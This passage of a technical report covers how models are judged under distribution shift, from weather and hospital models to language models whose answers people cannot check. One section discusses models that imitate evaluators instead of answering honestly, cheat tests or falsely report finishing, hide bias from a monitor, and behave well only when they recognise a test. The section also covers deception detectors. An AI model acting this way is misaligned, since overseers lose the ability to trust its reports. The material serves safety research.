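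A storm's track can also be unprecedented. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Averaging over ordinary cases hides this weakness, as it does errors in strong storms.

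### Which checks gave the right warning

| Check | Result in this case | What it shows about a storm stronger than any observed |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in later years | Misleading, because it was similar with and without strong storms in training | Nothing about its strength |
| Accuracy on weaker storms | Misleading for the same reason | Nothing about its strength |
| Accuracy of tracks | Right about tracks, misleading about strength | Its likely path, if the surrounding winds are ordinary |
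| Retraining without any strong storms | Gave the right warning | The forecast is likely to be too weak |
| Retraining without one ocean's strong storms | Correctly showed that skill carries over between oceans | Little, since no ocean has had such a storm |
| Checking each variable's training range | Global pressure range would have passed Hurricane Lee, and local rainfall range would have flagged the good Dubai forecasts | A useful flag only if the comparison is with other tropical cyclones |
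| Agreement among retrained networks | Misleading, because all five made Lee too weak | Little, because they can all be too weak together |
| Balance between wind and pressure | Uninformative, because good and bad networks both failed | Nothing about its strength |
| Comparison with other AI models | Risky, because they made errors on the same events | Little, if they share the same training record |
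| Comparison with a physical model | Useful for record winds, mixed for heat and cold | A warning if the physical model makes the storm much stronger |

Generating storms with an AI model would not reliably show how often such a storm should occur. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) found that an AI copy of a simple climate model gave inaccurate frequencies for extreme heat waves. They got accurate frequencies from the climate model itself when they used AI forecasts only to choose which of its simulations to continue.

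A physical model's equations apply to storms beyond the historical record as well as to those within it. Its approximations of processes such as cloud formation are less certain, because scientists have been able to check them only against past weather. Its forecast of an unprecedented storm is also an extrapolation, but it can fail for different reasons than an AI model's. Alet and colleagues found that their AI model's errors were no more correlated with those of physical models than the physical models' errors were with one another, and often less. If a physical model forecasts a record-breaking hurricane and an AI model forecasts a moderate one, the AI model's better average score is a poor reason to dismiss the stronger forecast.

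## Language models on answers people cannot check

People ask language models questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a huge program contains a flaw that every reviewer would miss, or whether an AI system would behave well in a situation too dangerous to create. Here the source setting is the questions people can check, and the deployment setting is the questions they can't. Forecasters find out within days whether a weather model was right, but the labels for these questions may never arrive.

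### Two models with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the central difficulty in 2021. Suppose developers train a model until it answers honestly wherever people can check its answers. On other questions, it may still answer honestly, or it may give whatever answer people would believe. Both kinds of model pass the held-out test, because the test contains only questions people can check.

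Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Engineers label the training programs without error. From these labels, one model could learn to report whether the code is correct, and another whether an engineer would think so. Their answers would differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineers to notice.

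Suppose a tenth of the programs in deployment have such flaws, and both models can spot them. Both models score 100% on the held-out test. In deployment, the honest model is right every time, while the imitator is right 90% of the time. Yet engineers reviewing the answers would agree with all the imitator's answers and think the honest model was wrong about a tenth of the programs.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the model believes it is the most probable one, so an honest answer can still be false. They proved that training can produce a model that imitates the evaluator's opinion instead of answering honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. In that case, the evaluator's opinion matches the truth on every training case, so honest and imitating models receive the same reward. A training method that depends only on behaviour, and does not favour one equally capable model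 over another, may therefore produce either. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, imitating models get more reward than honest ones, and every sufficiently capable model becomes an imitator.

The theorem describes a form of underspecification, but it doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome. Real training methods favour some solutions over others. Honesty might be easier to learn, because an imitator also needs a detailed picture of the evaluator. But imitation might be easier for a language model, which has already learned to predict what people write. Friedl and colleagues suggest that methods for examining a model's internal workings might provide better feedback.

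### Where something else supplies the label

A program can label some answers right or wrong even though no person could check them. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. If a model writes a million-line proof and the checker accepts it, the theorem is proved. Nobody has to read the proof or ask whether the model has handled one that long before. People only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they wanted.

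In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not, such as judging what an experiment on one AI system implies about the next. They are mainly concerned with fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train a model to win approval on those, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. One proposed remedy, scalable oversight, includes splitting a task into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues object that someone must then combine the parts, whose errors may be correlated, and that no existing method does this well.

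Impossible tasks also provide labeled examples, because any report of success on them must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two models from earlier in 2026, both since superseded. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures are direct evidence of false reporting, but they don't show how often it happens on possible tasks.

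### Hiding labels that exist

When there are no labels to check a model's answers against, researchers mainly simulate the problem. They take questions whose answers they know, treat some as uncheckable, train a model on the rest, and then use the hidden answers to score it. For example, people who read only English could train a model on questions about French grammar and vocabulary, whose answers they can look up. They could then ask it whether a French writer sounds angry, and have bilingual readers mark its answers.

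In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 such rehearsals in eight categories. They tested reward models, which compare two responses and pick the one that follows an instruction better.

| Category | Example of training data | Example of test data |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Quality | Poor responses against worse ones | Good responses against better ones |
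| Difficulty | Easy visual puzzles | Hard visual puzzles |
| Similarity to internet text | Ordinary Python | Python with altered rules |
| Encoding | Instructions in English | Instructions in Spanish |
| Context | Mathematics problems | Fiction about someone good at mathematics |
| Unwanted personas | Ordinary instructions | Instructions that offer a reward for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | The better response is shorter | The better response is longer |

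A model can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge it needs. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues divided the model's accuracy after training on the source data by the best accuracy they could get by training on data like the test's. They called the result elicitation. If a model scores 63% after training on the source data but could have scored 90% after training on data like the test's, its elicitation is 70%.

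The results looked very good across the first six categories. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained only to judge Python answers, was right on 84% of US history questions, an elicitation of 87%. From these categories alone, a team might have concluded that the model had learned to recognise when a response follows instructions.

The last two categories, which the researchers designed to expose particular failures, gave the opposite result. When an instruction offered $100 for disobeying it, the reward models often chose the disobedient response. They also chose accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Their choices were correct on only 66% of test examples, but on 70% they matched a crude rule of picking the response that was more predictable to the original language model.

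Larger models did better in the first six categories but not, on average, in the last two. Small models' results still helped predict where larger ones would fail. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.95 with that of the 30-billion-parameter model, but this may not hold over a much larger jump in size.

Clymer and colleagues made a benchmark from 15 of the hardest shifts and compared several training methods on it. The best method, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activations, was close to chance or worse on six of the shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate than this method when the training and test data were of the same kind (94% against 86%), but it improved less on the untrained model when the data differed.

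These experiments used old models. They also share a limitation with newer experiments, which is that people could already do every task, so a model could succeed by imitating human judgement. In the French example, the internet has many sound explanations of French texts, written by people who understand them. Success on such tasks is weaker evidence about how a model will do on questions that nobody has answered correctly.

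### From easy questions to hard ones

Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones is the most common rehearsal, and earlier studies of it disagreed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, thought one reason might be that most of them relied on people to say which questions were hard. They instead measured difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

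chance that a model answers correctly = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *β*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is higher by 2, it is 88%.

Researchers divided each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, some models did worse than before training. Results also varied by dataset and model. On a set of school mathematics problems, training carried over moderately well between difficulty levels for Qwen models but hardly at all for Llama models.

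The difficulty scores had little relation to human measures such as school grade. A team that trains a model on questions people find easy and tests it on questions people find hard may therefore be testing only a small change in difficulty for the model. The finding also limits what we can conclude about honesty from the experiment, because a question that people cannot check can be easy for the model. Kordi and colleagues measured whether models learned to solve harder problems, whereas an honesty test measures whether a model will report an answer it already has.

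A change in a problem's format can matter more than a change in its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems usually helped models solve harder ones in the same format, but gave almost no gain, or made results worse, when the same procedure appeared in another format. A two-stage training plan did transfer skill between formats.

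Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, came closer to the honesty problem by asking whether methods could draw true-or-false judgements out of models without labels for the task itself. Some methods learned from labels on a much easier task. Others used no labels and looked for judgements that were consistent, so that a claim and its denial got opposite answers. The researchers added three complications that standard test sets lack:

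- **A distracting cue.** When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. On political statements, nearly all the methods sorted claims by political leaning even when the prompt asked which were factually correct.
- **Few examples of one kind.** The task was to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that were at least 99% safe. Only the method trained on an easier task had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.
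- **Questions with no right answer.** The methods were about as confident in judging political opinions as in judging arithmetic.

No method did consistently well, and combining methods helped only partly. Some label-free methods separate claims into two groups without indicating which group is true. The researchers used the hidden labels to decide, which gave these methods an advantage. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use such a method could fail without anyone noticing. They did not test methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better.

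*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers, after a filter removes those that are probably wrong. Strong models trained this way did about as well in general knowledge, mathematics and chess as those trained on the true answers. The filter uses the weaker model's internal activations, and it still worked when the questions changed within the same subject. To use it on questions people cannot check, developers would have to assume that it also works on those.

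### Whether deception detectors transfer

A detector that revealed when a language model was deceiving people would be useful even if nobody knew the right answer. Most proposed detectors are probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. But a probe is a predictive model too. Researchers fit it to examples they have labelled honest or deceptive, then hope it works on cases they can't label.

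Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test such a detector. In strategic deception, the dangerous kind, a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A poker player does this by bluffing, whereas a stick insect misleads predators without trying to. The paper gives three reasons why it's hard to tell whether a model's deception is strategic.

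A language model's misleading behaviour may be a reflex rather than an attempt to deceive. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. In a less clear case, a model learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model wrote more critical summaries of the other applicants, which the monitor did not catch. This could be a plan to hide information or a habit that training rewarded.

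Role-play is another difficulty. Researchers often get deceptive examples by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, and the model may only be following instructions. The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be honest.

Researchers can test whether a model's false answers are strategic deception by changing the circumstances so that the answers can't mislead anyone. A poker player has no reason to bluff when they know their opponent has seen their cards. Similarly, a model that keeps giving false answers in these circumstances is probably not deceiving strategically. Smith and colleagues also discuss workarounds, such as detecting any statement the model believes is false, whatever its purpose, or using the model's written reasoning to label examples. They consider these valuable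 but insufficient.

Results on transfer are mixed. *Rift* (2026) reports that a detector built on one family of models, Qwen, could detect deception in two others, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. However, the prompts that asked for lies averaged 73 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the honest ones 43, so the detector could have been responding to length. When the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length, the detector still transferred between languages, but transfer between model families became less reliable. The examples used to test transfer between families also came from role-play, so even a robust result might reflect how models play a liar.

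Narrower detectors aren't clearly better. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built detectors for particular types of deception. In 8 of 16 cases, the detector built for a type ranked in the top three at detecting it, compared with about 3 expected from random ranking. The paper leaves open whether these results apply to models that plan and use tools over many steps.

The most worrying evidence concerns the test examples. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), other researchers found that models fine-tuned to lie often don't believe the statements they deny. When those researchers built lying models whose beliefs they had verified, detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse, but a language model that read the liar's written reasoning still did well. This is a good reason to read the reasoning for now, although Smith and colleagues doubt that doing so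 will be a complete solution for future models.

### What a clean record proves

Even with no shift at all, rare failures are hard to rule out. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the exact bound from the start of the report puts its failure rate, with 95% confidence, no higher than the *p* that satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
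|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the limit. But a model that fails once in a million uses would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses, and 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of revealing a failure.

The limit on the failure rate applies only if the tests are a random sample of real uses. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions may provide little more information than 100 tests, which would put the limit near 3%. If 1% of real uses are of a kind the tests left out, the model could fail on all of them, which would add 10 million failures in a billion uses.

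When people struggle to check answers, a clean record means only that nobody noticed a failure. If reviewers catch half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 clean tests doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%. No number of clean tests can show that a kind of failure is rare if reviewers never catch it.

### Scoring people's predictions

Since tests can't cover every use, evaluators have to predict how a model will behave in untested ones. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes measuring how accurate these predictions are. In one version, a developer gives a regulator a model and its test results. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind, with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer. Without running the model, the developer predicts whether it will pass each one. The regulator then runs the tests and scores the predictions.

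A high prediction score can be misleading if most of the tests have the same outcome. If a model succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks, someone who knows nothing else about it can score 90% by predicting success every time. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. With 100 tests, a lead of two or three points over that group could easily be luck. The direction of errors also matters, because underestimating a dangerous ability usually does more harm than overestimating it.

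Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be a better use of the effort, and that all developers' predictions may be too poor for scores to distinguish between them. The method also needs new tests that someone can mark. It can show that developers understand how a model behaves on unfamiliar tasks with checkable answers, which makes their predictions about uncheckable tasks more credible, but it can't test those predictions.

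Ordinary users make similar predictions every time they decide what to use a model for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other, so they concentrated on pairs where it was likely to.

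These expectations can make a better model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users may correctly use the weaker model only for arithmetic, where it is always right. If they conclude that the stronger model can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is right only two-thirds of the time.

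The study's data suggest that this happens in practice. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction made people overconfident. GPT-4 was among the most capable models tested, so the size of the effect may differ today. The study tested judgements after a single answer, and people who use a model for months probably learn more about where it fails, though they can't learn this from answers they can't check.

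### When the model can recognize a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If it can tell the two apart, being tested is itself a distribution shift. The clues can be obvious, as in Bowkis and colleagues' example of an AI research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Some system cards published with new models in 2026 describe signs that the models detected when they were being tested.

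In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger sorts evaluations by what evaluators must assume about such a model.

| Evaluation | What evaluators do | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model as it is | Give it tasks and record what it does | It does not adapt its behaviour to the test |
| Testing after training with rewards | First reward it for succeeding at the task | It does not avoid ever trying the behaviour that would earn a reward |
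| Testing after training on examples | First train it on worked examples of the same task | It cannot interfere with how training changes it |
| Testing people's understanding of the model | Assess how well they can explain its internal workings | Not yet known |

Hubinger is most confident in tests that first train the model on examples, because a model would need very detailed knowledge of its own training to interfere. But such tests only show whether a model can do something, and honesty is a question about what it does by default. The most direct way to observe default behaviour is to test the model as it is, which depends on the assumption Hubinger trusts least.

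Making tests more realistic may not be enough. Hubinger borrows an example from Christiano in which a model misbehaves only after it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody knows those factors, so no evaluator can include them in a test. If someone later finds them, the model can confirm them with a single multiplication. A model could treat everything as a test until it saw evidence of this kind. The example is extreme, and it matters only if a model has a reason to hide its behaviour. Hubinger thinks models are quite likely to develop such a reason as they advance, but many researchers disagree.

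Test results are also weaker evidence when a model recognizes most tests. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 10,000 tests, only 500 show how it behaves when it does not recognize a test. The upper limit on its failure rate in such cases rises from 0.03% to 0.6%, or 6 million failures in a billion uses. Even that limit assumes that the 500 tests resemble ordinary use.

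Evaluators can look for the problem by running the same task with and without signs that might identify it as a test, such as an invented company name. If the model behaves differently, its other test results are poor evidence of how it behaves in use. If it doesn't, it may still be responding to a sign the evaluators left in both versions.

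## Deciding on use, collecting labels and monitoring

After running the checks, someone has to decide whether to use the model, often with conflicting evidence. Suppose developers have fitted a model to data from five hospitals to predict which ward patients will deteriorate within 48 hours. Managers at a sixth hospital want senior doctors to see flagged patients first. They have 5,000 recent patient records but no labels, because a doctor would have to read each chart to find out who deteriorated.

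### A one-page record

The managers can set out their reasoning on one page. All the figures here are invented.

| Entry | What the managers write |
|---|---|
| Use | Doctors see flagged patients first and everyone else the same day |
| Tolerable error | 15% of patients misclassified |
| Assumption | Patients with the same readings are as likely to deteriorate here as at the five source hospitals |
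| Reason to believe it | The hospitals define deterioration the same way and use the same monitors |
| Range of plausible error | 4% to 14% for the 88% of patients who resemble source patients, unknown for the other 12%, who are mostly on dialysis |
| Checks that could have failed and did not | Holding out each source hospital in turn; comparison with a model that uses only nurses' observations (9% disagreement, against a limit of 15% set in advance) |
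| Checks that failed | Coverage of dialysis patients |
| Decision | Run the model silently for two months, then use it for covered patients and keep the old paper score for the rest |
| Result that would reverse it | 48 or more errors among 400 covered patients drawn at random |
| Review date | In six months, or sooner if treatment or equipment changes |

The range comes from the held-out hospitals, where the model's error rates were 7%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 11%. If the sixth hospital is like a random draw from the same group, the 95% prediction interval for covered patients is 4% to 14%. The error rate for dialysis patients could be from 0% to 100%, so the range for the whole hospital is 4% to 24%. The managers restrict the model to covered patients because the range for those patients is below the 15% limit, while the range for the whole hospital includes it.

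The error limit should depend on the alternative to the model. If the paper score misclassifies 20% of patients, rejecting a model that misclassifies 16% would make care worse.

Averaging the checks into one score would hide the problem with dialysis patients. Two passes and one failure make 67%, and rerunning the model with ten new random seeds could add ten passes and raise the score to 92% without adding any information about dialysis. Checks that use only the inputs also can't reveal a difference in how doctors at the sixth hospital define deterioration, so passing them is no evidence against that problem. Instead of feeding into an average, each result should change the range, the group of patients the range applies to, or the confidence in the assumption behind it.

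### Between full use and refusal

| Option | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model only on covered inputs | Other patients need another method, and they may be the ones with most to gain | Familiar-looking patients have different outcomes here |
| Let the model abstain on doubtful cases | Staff must handle every case it passes on | The model is confident and wrong |
| Keep a person or an older method in charge | The hospital gives up much of the time the model could save | People stop checking and copy the model's answer |
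| Release in stages | Patients wait longer for any benefit | Failures are too rare for a short trial, or begin after it |

Abstaining lowers a model's error rate only if its errors are concentrated among the cases it is least sure of. Suppose a model makes 10 errors per 100 patients and abstains on the 20 it is least confident about. If 6 of the errors are among those 20, the error rate on the other 80 falls to 5%. If only 2 are, the rate stays at 10%, even though staff have taken on 20 extra cases.

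Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a way to set the threshold with a guarantee:

1. Experts label a random sample of the cases.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of all cases that are both below it in uncertainty and wrong.
3. Find the lowest threshold at which that limit exceeds the tolerated error.
4. Experts label every case at or above that threshold, and the model's answers stand for the rest.

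With a sample of 200 and a tolerated error of 5%, the exact bound from the start of the report allows at most 4 sampled cases that are below the threshold and wrong. The guarantee covers only the batch the sample came from, so next year's patients need a new sample. Candès and colleagues also consider a model that is confident but always wrong on one group, and uncertain but always right on another. Experts then have to label the whole second group, even though the model is already right about every case in it. The guarantee still holds, but most of the savings in expert labeling disappear.

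A staged release usually starts with a silent trial, in which the model makes live predictions that staff don't see. *DEPLOYR* reports silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROC was generally several points lower than on past records, possibly in part because some data in the hospital's archive weren't available when the models made their predictions. *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final decision on the silent trial. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a similar process for a model that predicts death after surgery. AUROC fell modestly on new patients, and clinicians then piloted the model in a subset of cases. A pilot is still necessary after a silent trial because a silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the predictions.

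### What a few labels buy

If the true error rate is 10%, labelling 100 random deployment cases measures it to within about 5.9 percentage points, and labelling 400 measures it to within 2.9. If the sixth hospital found 10 errors in 100 cases, its interval would run from 4.1% to 15.9%, which is too wide to show whether the model meets the 15% limit. Finding 40 errors in 400 would narrow the interval to between 7.1% and 12.9%, enough to show that the model meets the limit.

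The record's limit of 48 errors comes from the same formula. The top of the interval is just under 15% with 47 errors in 400 and just over 15% with 48. Because the rule rejects a model unless the whole interval is below 15%, a model with a true error rate of 10% would still fail about one time in ten.

Estimating a model's miss rate takes more labeled charts when the outcome is rarer. If 10% of patients deteriorate, a sample of 400 charts includes only about 40 patients who did. If the model misses 20% of those 40, the estimated miss rate has a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way.

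*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) gives a general rule for how many fresh labelled cases are enough to measure a model's score to within α, with a chance δ of failing. The number is proportional to ln(1/δ)/α². With the constants from a standard inequality, 738 labels are enough to measure an error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the true rate is.

Choosing between two models can take fewer labels, because only the cases where they disagree show which is better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* on batches of images from several visual styles. Always using an alternative prediction rule lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Switching to it only when it made fewer errors on three labelled images per batch raised accuracy on the remaining images by 1.8 points. The gain was 0.9 points when the three images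 were picked at random.

### Labels from convenient places

Hospitals often already have labels for some patients, such as those whose doctors ordered a follow-up test. Those patients may be sicker or easier to diagnose than the rest, and collecting more labels in the same way does not correct the difference.

Zhang and colleagues show that it can make matters worse. Suppose a new model is really 2 points more accurate than an old one, but appears 2 points less accurate among patients with a follow-up test. If the difference between the models on a single case has a standard deviation of 0.4, the chance of picking the wrong model is:

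| Labels | Random patients | Patients with a follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 69% |
| 400 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,600 | 2% | 98% |

Weighting can correct for uneven labelling, but only under certain assumptions. Ulichney and Coston note that their estimator relies on four, two of which can't be checked from the data: covariate shift and the assumption described earlier about which patients get tested. A third, that every kind of patient has some chance of getting a label, can be partly checked. Labelling a random sample of the deployment patients avoids these assumptions, for the reason given earlier for maps.

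### Adding predictions to a small labelled sample

Unlabelled cases can make a small random sample go further. The simplest method, prediction-powered inference, adds a correction from the labelled cases to an average over the unlabelled ones:

estimate = (average prediction over *N* unlabelled cases) + (average of label minus prediction over *n* labelled cases).

For an error rate, the "label" is whether the deployed model was wrong, and the "prediction" can be whether a second model disagrees with it. Suppose the two models disagree on 12% of 5,000 unlabelled patients. In a random sample of 100 labelled patients, they disagree on 10 and the deployed model is wrong on 9. The estimated error rate is 12% + (9% − 10%) = 11%.

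The correction is essential, because *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports that treating predictions as true labels gave intervals that missed the true value in all its applications. But with poor predictions, the corrected interval can be wider than one from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ, which shrinks towards zero when the predictions are uninformative. With λ at 0.56, the estimate in the example becomes 9% + 0.56 × (12% − 10%) = 10.1%.

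Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb for planning such a study. When unlabelled cases are plentiful, the number of labels needed falls by a proportion about equal to the squared correlation between predictions and labels. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 10% of patients, and the second model disagrees with it on 70% of those errors and 5% of its right answers. The squared correlation between disagreement and error is then 0.37, so about 250 labels would give the same precision as 400 labels without the second model.

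*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the usual intervals become less reliable in small samples, where resampling methods are an alternative. The labelled and unlabelled cases also have to come from the same population, so prediction-powered inference can't correct for labels having been collected in convenient places.

### Monitoring without labels

A model that passes every check at launch can fail later as patients and treatments change. Labels may arrive slowly, so researchers have designed tests that use incoming cases without their labels.

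*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on new data is within a chosen margin of its accuracy on source data. Like average thresholded confidence, the method relies on the model's own outputs.

1. Calculate 12 signals for each case in a separate labelled source set, such as the model's highest confidence and the gap between its top two answers.
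2. Fit a logistic regression that uses the signals to predict whether the model is right.
3. Apply it to labelled test cases and unlabelled new cases, and average the predicted chances of being right in each group.
4. Run a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. The starting hypothesis is that accuracy on the new data is lower by more than the margin.
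5. Declare the model suitable if the test rejects that hypothesis at the 5% level. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

On satellite images from later years and other regions, with a margin of zero, the filter declared the model suitable in 1.8% of the cases where the model was unsuitable (false positives). Across nearly 29,000 experiments, it never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. Those experiments recombined three trained models and 46 sets of user images, each with at least 666 images, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

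The 5% limit on false positives is guaranteed only if the regression's errors are known on both the test data and the new data, and the regression often overestimated accuracy on the new data. Pouget and colleagues suggest using a small labelled sample to correct the margin. If the regression overstates accuracy by 3 points on the new data and by nothing on the test data, a margin of 5 points becomes 2. The filter is designed for covariate shift and average accuracy, so it could miss a change in what the labels mean or a failure in a small group. Repeated use also needs a correction, because an unsuitable model would have a 93% chance of passing at least one of 52 independent weekly tests with a 5% false-positive rate.

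*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which starts from the opposite hypothesis, that nothing has changed. It raises an alarm when versions of the model disagree unusually often.

1. Train a neural network whose last layer has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set, so that it can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions.
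2. Draw a batch of held-out source inputs. For each version, measure how often its answers differ from the model's usual answers, and record the highest rate.
3. Repeat this many times to learn which maximum rates are normal.
4. Calculate the maximum for a deployment batch of the same size, and raise an alarm if it is at or above the 90th percentile of the normal rates.

With that cut-off, about 10% of batches set off a false alarm when nothing has changed, which means roughly five false alarms a year with weekly checks. The table shows how often D3M detected shifts known to harm the model.

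| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, new hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart-disease results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 cases. An older method, Detectron, did better in several of these tests, but it needs the training data and further training each time it checks a batch. D3M needs neither, which matters when privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping other hospitals' records.

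Nguyen and colleagues also predicted deaths within 14 days among hospital patients. D3M raised few alarms over several years in which performance barely changed. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell clearly, and both D3M and the other methods detected the drop. After an alarm, staff could label a random sample of recent cases before deciding whether to retrain the model.

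### Harmful and harmless shift

People will soon ignore a monitor that goes off whenever the patient population changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) introduced CALD, which is meant to react only when a shift makes the model worse. CALD is designed for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), models for tabular data that take labelled examples as part of their input and need no retraining for a new task.

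CALD briefly retrains the model's final layers to predict some labelled source cases correctly while giving predictions on the new batch that differ from the original ones. These goals conflict less when the new cases are unfamiliar, so the loss on the source cases falls further. CALD repeats this with batches of source data to find the normal range of losses, then raises an alarm if the loss for a new batch is in the lowest 5% of that range. With *K* source batches, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/(*K* + 1), or about 7% for 50 batches.

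Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts, seven of which lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. With one of two networks, TabICL, it detected six of those seven at least 99% of the time and the other 71% of the time. On the seven harmless shifts, it correctly raised no alarm for at least 87% of batches on three, 76% and 42% on two others, and 0% on the last two. None of the 15 other methods had a better overall balance of detection and false alarms. The researchers chose a training setting for each dataset using examples of the shift. A hospital wouldn't have those examples, and the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover settings chosen this way. A fixed setting gave similar average detection.

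They also explain why no monitor of this kind can perfectly distinguish harmful changes in the inputs from merely new ones. Suppose a model makes mistakes only on patients over 80. If a hospital starts to see more 30-year-olds and fewer 50-year-olds, the model's inputs change but its error rate doesn't. A monitor that responds to any change in the inputs may still raise an alarm. CALD doesn't cover label shift or concept shift.

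Even with labels, staff can monitor the wrong measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its AUROC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 over six simulated years of use. But its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, which would matter far more to someone planning beds.

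### When use changes the outcomes

Acting on a prediction can change whether it comes true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two examples. A warning that a patient will return to hospital may prompt care that prevents the return, while a prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which can cause the death.

A good model can look bad when treatment prevents the outcomes it predicted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without the model, and treatment prompted by its alerts prevents half the cases among flagged patients.

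| | Without action on alerts | With action on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 80% | 67% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40% | 20% |

Someone who saw only the last column might retire the model, even though it hasn't changed. In simulations for *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) found that when alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of flags that were correct was about 65% below its true value.

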